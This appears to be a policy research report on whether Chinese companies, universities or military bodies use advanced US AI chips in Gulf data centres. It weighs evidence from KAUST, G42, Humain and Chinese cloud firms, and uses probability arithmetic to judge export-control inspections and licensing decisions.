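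A sound estimate of Chinese use would need the number of advanced chips in each host country, the share rented to Chinese-headquartered customers and the hours those customers used. Nvidia has the chip numbers, at least for its direct sales. Operators have the rental shares and hours, and those covered by Nvidia's 51 per cent condition now have a commercial reason to work out the shares. BIS's August review may have produced a better estimate than any public one.

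### Which evidence revealed the user

| Kind of evidence | What it revealed | Did it show hosted use? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks to reporters | The Indosat contract; the Megaspeed investigation | Yes for Indosat, with the companies and number of chips |
| Company records | Possible Chinese ties among Megaspeed's owners | No |
| Trade data | Megaspeed's imports; 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China | No |
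| Procurement notices | Purchases by Chinese universities and military bodies | Only where a buyer sought to rent |
| Scientific papers | Chips that Chinese authors say they used | Sometimes, but seldom the location |
| Official inquiry | Suspicions about Megaspeed; the accusation against Moonshot | Alleged, without published proof |

Only the leak about Indosat identified the seller, the operator and the user together. Contracts show all three better than any other record, and salespeople, lawyers and executives have them. Trade data and company records helped investigators notice a suspiciously large buyer, but someone still had to find out who its customers were.

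Officials credit routine monitoring only in the Megaspeed case. They have not said what activity looked suspicious, and they published their account when they were under pressure to show that they had acted. If the account is accurate, the monitoring worked, but slowly. Megaspeed's imports began in 2022, the investigation began in 2024, and investigators first asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The Commerce Department was also looking for diverted chips. In none of the published accounts of the three cases did a customer check, a usage log or a sensor reveal a Chinese tenant.

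This is not surprising in the Indonesian case. Aivres and Indosat knew who the customer was, but renting to it was lawful, so they had no duty to tell BIS. The remote access rule changes that for large rentals. If INF Tech still uses the racks, its supplier needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS should learn about the arrangement from the application.

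## What is known about Chinese use of Gulf chips

Public reporting up to December 2026 has not confirmed any Chinese tenant of advanced AI chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and nobody has published a Gulf contract comparable to INF Tech's in Jakarta. Such tenants may still exist, because operators keep their customer lists private. The public evidence consists of a university dispute from 2023, one press report of negotiations, and many business ties that would make renting easy.

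### KAUST and AceGPT

In 2023 KAUST was waiting for Shaheen III, a supercomputer meant to be 20 times as powerful as its existing one. DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023) reported that the university was due to receive 3,000 H100s by the end of that year. About 20 per cent of its students and 34 per cent of its postdoctoral researchers were Chinese.

In autumn 2023, Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at KAUST, launched AceGPT, an Arabic language model, with the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023), a *Financial Times* article, reported that the project had alarmed people inside KAUST.

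Staff at KAUST were mainly afraid of losing the new chips. They believed Washington might hold up the delivery if the university stayed close to Chinese institutions, and many had told its leaders so. The historian Chris Miller told DW that Chinese firms might use Middle Eastern countries to reach chips they could not buy. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought US officials were probably more concerned about espionage, reverse engineering and accidental transfer. Neither the staff nor the two experts said that a Chinese institution had already used KAUST's chips.

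#### What the university said

KAUST told the *Financial Times* that AceGPT was one professor's individual research project and "had not been run on Kaust supercomputer Shaheen II". This is credible because Shaheen II used ordinary Intel processors, which are poorly suited to training a language model. The statement did not cover other machines at KAUST or in Shenzhen. The first version of AceGPT cannot have used KAUST's new H100s either, since they had not arrived when KAUST made the statement in October 2023. The newspaper did not report which chips the team used.

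The team would not have needed a supercomputer to train AceGPT. *ALLaM* (2024) describes AceGPT as two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained from Meta's Llama 2. If the team trained the larger model on 10 billion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, the training would have taken 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations. One server with eight A100s, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, would finish in about nine days. A laboratory in either country could have done this, so the collaboration alone is weak evidence that the Shenzhen partners used chips in Saudi Arabia.

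KAUST also said that outsiders could use its computers only under "strict, internationally compliant controls", which it did not describe. For Shaheen III, it said that only its system administrator and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American company building the machine, would have physical access or access to the system software. Those limits make it harder to steal a chip or tamper with the machine, but they do not restrict who can run a job, because an ordinary user needs neither kind of access.

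An account from one unnamed KAUST staff member comes closer to evidence of use. The staff member told the *Financial Times* that Chinese universities offered cheaper interns and students for routine work, including testing GPUs. If so, people enrolled at Chinese universities may have run programs on KAUST's hardware, though the article does not specify which GPUs, and testing a chip is very different from training a model on it.

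Joint degrees make it even harder to tell which institution a computing job is for. In September 2023 KAUST and the Shenzhen university agreed to select doctoral students together and award them degrees from both institutions, according to CUHK, the Shenzhen university's parent institution. A student on that programme who trains a model at KAUST is doing research for both a Saudi and a Chinese university. The account and the job would look the same whichever university benefits more.

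#### What happened afterwards

Work on AceGPT continued after the dispute. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) describes version 1.5, in which the developers gradually enlarged the model's Arabic vocabulary. The licence requirement of November 2023 allowed BIS to attach conditions about Chinese users to any advanced chips that KAUST received from then on.

In 2024 Edward Byrne succeeded Tony Chan as president of KAUST. Chan had signed agreements with universities in Shenzhen and co-written an essay arguing that America should stop trying to prevent China's rise. GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* reports that Byrne signalled KAUST would put American technology first and would cut ties with China if those ties threatened its supply of chips. The article does not report that KAUST had ended any particular project.

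The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi has attracted similar suspicion on weaker evidence. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites the university's Chinese connections and its access to technology from leading American firms, and concludes that China could use it, or others like it, to get around US controls. This is a reason to check the university's guest accounts, but it does not show that any Chinese institution has one.

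### G42's ties to China

G42 has a much longer history with Chinese companies than KAUST has with Shenzhen, and it will control far more chips. In 2023 Kerr and colleagues described G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and said it had worked with China on vaccines and laboratory testing.

*The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Officials feared that China could obtain genetic data and American technology through G42.

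In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Early in 2024 G42's investment fund said it had sold its holdings in China, which had reportedly included a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

None of these reports describes a Chinese customer running a job on G42's Nvidia chips. The fears about genetic data concern a different technology, and a company could mishandle medical records yet keep careful control of its data centres. The sale of the ByteDance stake is equally weak evidence about the chips, because G42 could own shares in ByteDance without renting it servers, and could still rent it servers after selling the shares.

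The Huawei equipment is more closely connected to the chips, because a supplier that maintains a data centre's network may be able to see traffic or reach the machines that control access. This is a security risk, but a customer check would miss it because such access would not make Huawei a tenant. Removing the equipment would reduce the risk, and an inspector could confirm the removal by visiting.

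The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes some Gulf AI companies' turn towards American partners as fragile, because Chinese infrastructure is still running in the region. But G42 has more to lose than it did in 2023. Its licence-free access to chips comes up for renewal in April 2027, and an unlicensed Chinese tenant above the threshold would give BIS a strong reason to refuse. G42 is therefore less likely to knowingly evade the rules on a large scale, though this incentive does little to stop a customer from deceiving the company.

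### The reported talks about Rubin chips

The clearest sign that Chinese companies want Gulf capacity is a *Wall Street Journal* report from January 2026. *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (The Lowdown Blog, 2026) reproduces the report's opening, in which Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, says the gap between China and the United States may be "actually widening". Tang blamed a shortage of chips. Nvidia had just introduced Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and had named American customers but no Chinese ones.

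According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, the *Journal* reported that Chinese AI companies had begun negotiating access to Rubin systems in data centres outside China, particularly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Some had already rented Blackwell chips and found it expensive and awkward. A tenant may have to share capacity, wait in a queue and accept the provider's setup, all of which slow a large training run.

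The report is good evidence of interest, but Tom's Hardware's account names no Gulf company, data centre or signed contract. It refers to "the Middle East", which is a larger area than the Gulf. Negotiations often fail, and these were for chips that Nvidia had only just announced.

Tom's Hardware added that such deals had generally been considered legal until that week. In most places they remained legal until November. But the UAE's chip licences still limited Chinese remote access, so an Emirati operator negotiating in January might have needed BIS's permission or a change to its licence.

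Other evidence of Chinese demand points mostly to Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds solid evidence that Chinese firms rent chips in third countries. It says Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia, and suggests that Chinese companies avoid data centres in the United States partly because the US government can collect intelligence more easily there. The same worry might deter them from using a campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle operate, but it would matter less at a small Gulf provider with no American partner.

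The largest recent deal is also for chips in Indonesia. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300s there from Nscale, a British cloud company. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 360 million, 30 times the threshold in the remote access rule. Nscale faces a review under the new rule, and its agreements with Chinese companies are at different stages.

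Demand may now be shifting back to China. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2 December 2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. They could still spend some of the remainder on new rentals in the Gulf.

### Chinese cloud companies in the Gulf

Four large Chinese cloud businesses already operate in the Gulf or have announced plans to do so.

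| Company | Place | What it has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Dubai and Saudi Arabia | A second Dubai data centre in October 2025 |
| Huawei Cloud | Riyadh | A cloud region open since September 2023 |
| Tencent Cloud | Riyadh | Its first Middle East region, and an expansion in November 2026 |
| BytePlus, part of ByteDance | Riyadh | A first physical site in the region, with the Saudi telecom company Mobily |

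These companies mainly sell computing to customers in the Gulf. *Tencent expects Middle East gaming and super-apps boom* (Nagraj, 2025) reports that Tencent expected its Saudi business to be driven by games and "super-apps", which combine many services in one app. Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Tencent has since obtained a Saudi licence to serve government and financial clients, and has invested $150 million in the kingdom so far. *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (Jambi, 2026) reports that the company doubled its active overseas customers in a year.

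In Dubai, a company that makes digital humans agreed to use Alibaba's Qwen language model for Arabic-speaking avatars, according to Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud launches second data center in Dubai*. Zawya's *Huawei Cloud enables Saudi Arabia's path to AI leadership at LEAP 2025* (2025) presents Huawei's Riyadh cloud region as a place for Saudi organisations to build their own AI. In both cases Gulf customers use Chinese technology, whereas US officials worry about Chinese customers using American chips. The same data centre could serve both groups, since a cloud company can run its parent's jobs on capacity that its customers don't need.

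#### Which chips they run

There seems to be no reliable public inventory of the chips in these data centres. The centres could contain Nvidia GPUs, Chinese AI chips, or ordinary processors that run websites and databases. An announcement that mentions "AI workloads" doesn't show which chips are installed, because a cloud company can run a small model on almost any chip.

The announced details of the BytePlus site in Saudi Arabia don't show whether it will pass the 12 million TPP threshold. *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) says the site will host AI workloads for companies, government bodies and developers, but does not name the chips. The Saudi communications ministry, MCIT, puts the investment at more than $150 million. Passing the threshold would take 301 GB200s, which would cost about $13 million at the roughly $43,000 per chip that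 Indosat paid. BytePlus could therefore pass it with less than a tenth of the budget, or stay far below it by spending everything on buildings, storage and ordinary servers.

Export licences make some of these possibilities easier to check. BIS should have an application on file for any advanced AI chips that BytePlus or Mobily lawfully imports for the Riyadh site, or that Alibaba lawfully imported for its second Dubai data centre. Those files would not include smuggled chips or chips that arrived before the controls.

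In July 2025, Huawei offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. At the time of the report, no one had completed a purchase, and the Emirati parties had shown no interest. Chinese use of Ascend chips in Riyadh would raise few of the US export law questions that Nvidia chips raise, so an investigator who finds a Chinese tenant still needs to identify which chips it uses.

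### Humain's promises and its customers

When President Trump announced chip deals in the Gulf in May 2025, it was unclear whether there would be any limits on who could use the chips, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. Semafor describes the American terms for the Gulf as partly aimed at keeping Chinese technology firms out. The conditions in Humain's November 2025 licence are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether Humain has promised to refuse Chinese tenants, limit their numbers or only report them.

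The chief executive of Alat, an investment company backed, like Humain, by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said in May 2024 that Alat would divest from China if the United States asked. That promise covers Alat's investments, so it does not bind Humain or stop either company from selling services to a Chinese customer.

Humain also plans to reach customers through resellers. In September 2026 it announced a 250 MW data centre with Together AI, a San Francisco cloud company that will give its customers worldwide access to Humain's hardware, according to Middle East AI News (2026). By the Middle East Institute's ratio, the site could power about 125,000 chips. The 200 GB300s that fall under the remote access threshold would be 0.16 per cent of that number.

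The partners say they will serve Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so they are not seeking Chinese customers in particular. As an American company, Together AI also has a strong reason to follow American rules. But Humain would depend on Together AI to identify the companies behind its accounts.

DataVolt, Humain's partner at Oxagon, also wants to sell computing abroad. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) describes its attempt to speed up a $1 billion data centre. The business would need foreign tenants, some of whom could be Chinese, but the plan isn't evidence that any Chinese company has used chips there.

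### The argument over the remaining gaps

Dent (2026), a fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, argues in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that the November rule was a major step but leaves the Gulf exposed. Dent reasons that Emirati and Saudi operators are receiving the most advanced American chips while their countries keep close relations with China. Chinese users could gain access through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected equipment, possibly without the operator's knowledge. Operators therefore have to verify who owns their customers and whom individual users work for, and Washington has to be able to check that they have.

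The argument about verification is persuasive because a guest account or a front company can pass the November rule's headquarters test on paper. Dent is also right that G42's assurances are no substitute for examining its operations.

Dent's evidence about relations with China is weaker. Trade between Riyadh and Beijing makes contact between companies more likely, but it reveals little about who has an account on a particular cluster. Humain could have no Chinese tenants even in a country with many Chinese businesses, and a Chinese company could rent through a reseller in a country with few ties to China.

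The US government says it can both sell the chips and protect them. In May 2025 a National Security Council spokesperson told Axios that American leadership in AI and keeping technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". The administration loosened its controls on the UAE in July 2026, and Just Security found it unclear what the United States had received in return. In November the administration tightened the rules on remote access, which suggests that officials no longer considered the operators' existing obligations sufficient.

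The Emirati government presents itself as a committed American partner. Under its May 2025 framework with Washington, the Abu Dhabi campus is to meet "robust US security standards". *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the UAE and Qatar deepened their AI cooperation with Washington in November 2026. Neither commitment shows whether G42 has Chinese tenants.

Saudi Arabia is more open about working with both American and Chinese companies. In its account of the kingdom's data centres, the communications ministry (MCIT) lists Alibaba Cloud alongside Oracle and Google Cloud among the providers it has attracted. The Washington Institute's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* recommends deeper but conditional American cooperation with the kingdom. This seems more practical than demanding that Riyadh expel every Chinese technology company, because BIS can attach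 precise terms to the chips, though it would still have to find out whether operators follow them.

### The evidence for each kind of user

The evidence about use of Gulf chips is much stronger for some of the four kinds of Chinese user than for others. In the table, "permits" means that the evidence is consistent with use but does not show that it happened.

| User | Most relevant evidence in the Gulf | What it supports |
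|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | Reported talks about Rubin; Chinese cloud sites with undisclosed chips | Shows interest and permits use; no confirmed tenant found |
| Chinese university in a joint project | AceGPT and KAUST's joint degree with Shenzhen | Shows collaboration and permits use; the chips are unidentified |
| Chinese national at a Gulf institution | KAUST's many Chinese researchers; one staff member's account of GPU testing | Makes use very likely, but no published log confirms it |
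| Military body behind an intermediary | General warnings about access through third countries | Silent |

Use by Chinese nationals comes closest to being documented. GZERO reports that KAUST's researchers depend on high-end American chips, and about a third of the university's postdocs were Chinese in 2023. Some of them have almost certainly run jobs on Nvidia GPUs. Most of that work was probably ordinary research for KAUST, so it is a poor example of China gaining access through the Gulf.

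Nothing comparable exists for military users. A 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which DW cites, found that the Chinese military mostly bought AI chips through intermediaries, including shell companies. A military user renting chips in the Gulf would probably also go through intermediaries, so its name would be unlikely to appear in a press release or on a university's list of partners.

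## Judging a record with no proven diversion

Nobody has publicly proved that advanced AI chips have left a Gulf data centre for China, or that a Chinese company is renting them there. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly anyone has checked. An official who says there is "no evidence of diversion" may mean that nobody checked, that the check was easy to cheat, or that a thorough check found nothing.

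A check can be on file without having been carried out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 checks that BIS had approved for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 on shipments to China and Hong Kong. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and its managers learned this only from the audit. Anyone searching the files for violations in those 23 cases would have found none. In 2024 BIS selected only 174 of about 1.79 million shipments for checks, or roughly one in 10,000. Most of those shipments were not AI chips, though, and BIS may watch a few well-known Gulf data centres more closely.

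### What a clean check is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular Gulf data centre has a hidden Chinese tenant whose use breaks US rules. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior. Both this figure and the detection rates below are illustrative.

If 20 of 100 such data centres have a hidden tenant, a weak check that catches misuse 30 per cent of the time finds six and misses 14. The other 80 sites also pass, so 94 sites look clean, and 14 of those, or about 15 per cent, have a hidden tenant. A strong check that catches misuse 90 per cent of the time misses only two, so two of the 82 sites that look clean, or about 2 per cent, have a hidden tenant.

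If p is the prior and d is the chance that the check detects misuse, the general formula is:

probability of misuse after a clean check = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This version assumes that honest sites always pass.

| Prior | Nobody looked | Clean result, 30% detection | Clean result, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 9% |

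Two people can therefore read the same inspection report and honestly disagree. Someone who first put the chance of diversion at 50 per cent is still more worried after a strong check finds nothing than someone who first put it at 5 per cent was before the check.

Repeating a weak check helps only if each attempt could fail for a different reason. Seven independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of detection, would together do slightly better than one check with a 90 per cent chance. But if the operator passes by pausing the tenant's job before each visit, repeat visits add nothing because they all fail for the same reason.

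A check can also be strong for one question and useless for another. A rack count may detect theft reliably, but it does not change the 20 per cent probability of a hidden tenant. Lawful rental is not diversion, so a company could truthfully report no diversion even if Chinese customers were renting all the chips in its building.

### How many chips an inspector would have to check

An inspector who cannot examine every chip can examine a random sample. For example, a hidden tenant might be using 300 of the GB300s at a site that has 35,000, the number in the U.S. Department of Commerce approvals of November 2025. Those 300 have a combined TPP of 18 million, above the threshold in the remote access rule.

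Each randomly chosen chip has a 300 in 35,000 chance, about 0.86 per cent, of being one of the tenant's. The chance that n checks all miss is about:

(1 − 300 ÷ 35,000)ⁿ

An inspector who makes 350 checks, a manageable number for a site of this size, has about a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of the tenant's chips.

But inspecting a chip is enough only if the check reveals who is really using it. Reading serial numbers won't identify the tenant, however many chips the inspector samples. If the inspector also examines the account and contract behind each chip, and that identifies the true user 30 per cent of the time, the number of checks needed rises to about 1,160. This figure assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently. If all 300 chips are rented under one convincing false name, checking more of them will not reveal the real user.

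The chance of finding the tenant's chips also depends on how the inspector draws the sample. A tenant's chips usually sit together, and these 300 would fill four racks and part of a fifth. Picking five of the 487 racks at random and checking all 360 chips in them would be convenient, but it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one of the tenant's racks, even though it covers slightly more chips than the previous sample.

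Timing also limits what an inspection can find. If the tenant runs jobs only every other week, a one-day visit that checks live jobs has at most an even chance of seeing one, however many chips the inspector examines. Usage records for the past six months would be more useful, provided the operator has not edited them.

Advance notice weakens all of this because it lets an operator hide a tenant before the inspector arrives. A clean result is then almost as likely at a dishonest site as at an honest one, so it should barely change anyone's mind. Letting the operator choose the site also weakens an inspection. If a company shows an inspector three of its ten halls, even a perfect inspection clears only those three.

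### What officials and companies have said

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the broadest denial on 17 May 2025, days after a trip to the Gulf with President Trump. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg. He gave two reasons, that the systems weigh nearly two tons and that customers who want to keep buying "monitor themselves very carefully" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He cited no inspection, and by then the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed for about a year.

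Trump administration officials relied on similar arguments. In July 2025 David Sacks said, "I know that our Gulf state partners will honour our security agreement" (The National, 2025). That was a prediction, made four months before G42 and Humain received their licences. In March 2026 Sacks called fears about chips sold to the UAE "bogus" and argued that Iran would not be bombing the country's data centres if they served China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). This argument holds only if Iran knew who the tenants were and would have spared Chinese ones. Iran may simply have wanted to hit American companies in a country that hosts American forces.

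Combs also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying in August 2025 that chip smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should". Eleven months later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring banned servers.

In its annual report for fiscal year 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security credited export controls with ensuring that sensitive goods "were not diverted to parties of concern". Its end-use checks that year covered goods of every kind, and the same report describes the alleged Super Micro scheme, so Congress can hardly take the sentence to mean that nothing was diverted. The bureau cited the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology when it raised the country's status in July 2026, but that commitment is a reason for trust rather than an inspection result.

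Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 is more useful, because this time Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. They reported "no evidence that the claims" of diversion were substantiated, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Under further questioning, Huang said Megaspeed had been unwilling to let the visitors look inside some boxes. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this led Nvidia's general counsel to stop sales to the company. Huang said the decision was made in July 2025, but the government dates it to June.

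BIS would have rated such a visit "unverified". Nvidia's own lawyer considered the refusal serious enough to give up a large customer, although the visits may have found no proof of diversion.

Dummy equipment may fool even a thorough inspector. On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed a new indictment in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspections after sending the real ones to China, and that Megaspeed "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion*. One defendant has pleaded guilty and another not guilty. If the allegation about dummy servers is true, an honest inspector could have counted the right number of machines and reported that none were missing.

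None of these statements reports an inspection in the Gulf. No US agency appears to have published a finding, based on visits there, that the chips have stayed with their approved users. KAUST's denial about AceGPT concerned one project on one older computer.

### How much proof each decision needs

Officials do not need proof of a crime before they act. They could act, for example, if a firm founded in Dubai five months ago rents 300 GB300s from an operator in Riyadh, a company in Shenzhen pays the invoices, the users start work at 9 a.m. Beijing time, and the firm refuses to name its parent company.

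| Decision | What the decision-maker needs | Are these facts enough? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refuses the operator's next chip licence | A serious risk of misuse | Yes |
| A server maker holds back the next shipment | "Knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability | Probably, unless the operator can explain them |
| A court convicts the operator's manager | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including that the manager acted wilfully | No |

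BIS can refuse the licence because it is judging what might happen to the next shipment. It can also act against entities it has been unable to verify. In April 2025 it put 18 entities on its Unverified List because end-use checks could not establish their "legitimacy and reliability", according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS did not have to show that any of them had misused anything.

The server maker has to decide how serious the warning signs, or red flags, are. One red flag comes from the ownership rule that BIS suspended in 2025, so a seller should first check whether that rule applies again. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a customer has an owner on the Entity List but cannot find out how large the owner's share is, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains.

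Sincerely trusting a customer does not always protect a seller. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, assured senators that, to his knowledge, the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would do so. A company can fit that description and still have been aware of a high probability of diversion, particularly if someone had warned it. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, this is why a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company was told and when.

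A prosecutor would need much more evidence about the firm in Dubai. Nobody has shown where its parent is headquartered, what the chips computed or what the manager in Riyadh knew. The invoices would justify a search for those facts, but a jury could not convict on suspicion. Lesser measures are therefore more common than convictions. Across all types of goods, BIS issued 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025, and its investigations led to 65 convictions.

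The Megaspeed case shows how much these decisions can differ. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in mid-2025, and BIS put it on the Entity List in November 2026 because of a risk. By December, prosecutors had enough evidence to charge a Chinese executive who allegedly worked on Megaspeed's behalf, but they charged neither its former chief executive nor Huang. The attorney general said the department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Because these decisions rest on different standards, neither the listing nor the lack of charges establishes guilt or innocence.

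### Inferences from indirect evidence

Most public arguments about the Gulf start from motive and opportunity. Chinese companies want chips, Gulf operators want customers, and Gulf governments want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser at the research organisation RAND, told Axios in May 2025 that the Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets". These are sensible reasons to assign diversion some probability before examining the record. But setting that probability high because of China's ties to the Gulf, and then citing the same ties as new evidence, counts them twice. Operators also have a motive to refuse Chinese tenants, because BIS can cut off their supply of chips.

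Evidence from other countries is better, because it shows Chinese companies do rent chips abroad when they can. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, mentioned reports of Chinese remote access in "places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). INF Tech's rental in Jakarta also supports this.

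INF Tech's rental was lawful in Indonesia, but the same arrangement in Abu Dhabi could have broken the operator's licence. The legal position in the Gulf was closest to Indonesia's for approved UAE operators between July and November 2026, after the old licence limits had ended and before the remote access rule was in place. An investigator with limited time should look first at contracts from those four months, because a large rental signed then might have been entirely legal.

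The absence of public reports of Chinese tenants is weak evidence that there are none. Private companies do not announce most rentals, and Humain's first Blackwell chips arrived only in December 2025, so there has been little time for leaks. If a hidden rental had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public within a year, a year without reports would lower the estimated probability that one exists only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against a very large tenant, since more engineers, lawyers and salespeople would have to keep the rental secret.

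Chinese staff or partners are the weakest evidence of misuse. Suppose 90 per cent of institutions with misuse have such ties, but so do 80 per cent of those without. Learning that a university has Chinese partners would then raise the probability of misuse from 20 to 22 per cent. The Chinese researchers at KAUST, for example, are to be expected from ordinary scientific recruitment.

More specific facts can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose investigators find unexplained computing for an undeclared Chinese employer at 30 per cent of institutions with misuse and at 2 per cent of the others. Finding it at an institution would raise the probability of misuse there from the same prior to 79 per cent, whatever the researcher's nationality.

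### The cost of being wrong

If BIS misses a hidden tenant, the tenant can download its trained model and leave, and BIS cannot undo that. At the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, 300 GB300s could repeat that run in about five months. That would not produce a leading model in 2026, which is a reason to worry more about a tenant with thousands of chips. But a military user could matter a great deal even with few chips, because a small model could identify targets in drone footage. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls, argues that companies in China's military industrial base have already gained computing power through a breach in US export controls.

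Wrongful suspicion also does harm, much of it to people who have done nothing wrong. American prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 with hiding ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. A Gulf university that fears losing its chips may refuse an account, end a joint project or stop hiring from China even if nobody has been charged. The research lost as a result will go uncounted.

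Excessive caution can also drive customers away from the United States. The American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* weighs the risk of technology reaching China against the fear that export restrictions would let Beijing dominate AI in the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that clear American standards give buyers a reason to choose US technology over Chinese alternatives. If a buyer switches to Huawei, the United States loses the sale and BIS loses its influence over that data centre. Huawei found no Emirati buyers for its older chips in 2025, so the threat should not be exaggerated, but Chinese suppliers may have more to offer in a few years.

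Licensing delays do harm even when BIS eventually approves the exports. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* relays a Bloomberg report of a letter in which industry complained that approvals were taking several months and holding up billions of dollars of exports, some of them for allies. BIS reports an average approval time of 62 days for 2025. Both could be right, since that average covers about 30,500 applications, many of them for simpler goods than AI chips.

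An official can compare the two errors with a little arithmetic. Refusal makes sense when:

probability of misuse > cost of wrongful refusal ÷ (cost of wrongful refusal + cost of missed misuse)

If missing a hidden tenant would be nine times as harmful as refusing an honest operator, the official should refuse whenever the probability of a hidden tenant is above 10 per cent. The operator with a 20 per cent prior would still fail after the weak clean check, which lowers the probability to 15 per cent, but would pass after the strong one, which lowers it to 2 per cent. If the two errors were equally harmful, the cut-off would be 50 per cent and the operator would pass without any check. An official who fears a military tenant could therefore refuse an operator that an official who fears a Chinese shopping company's chatbot would approve on the same evidence.
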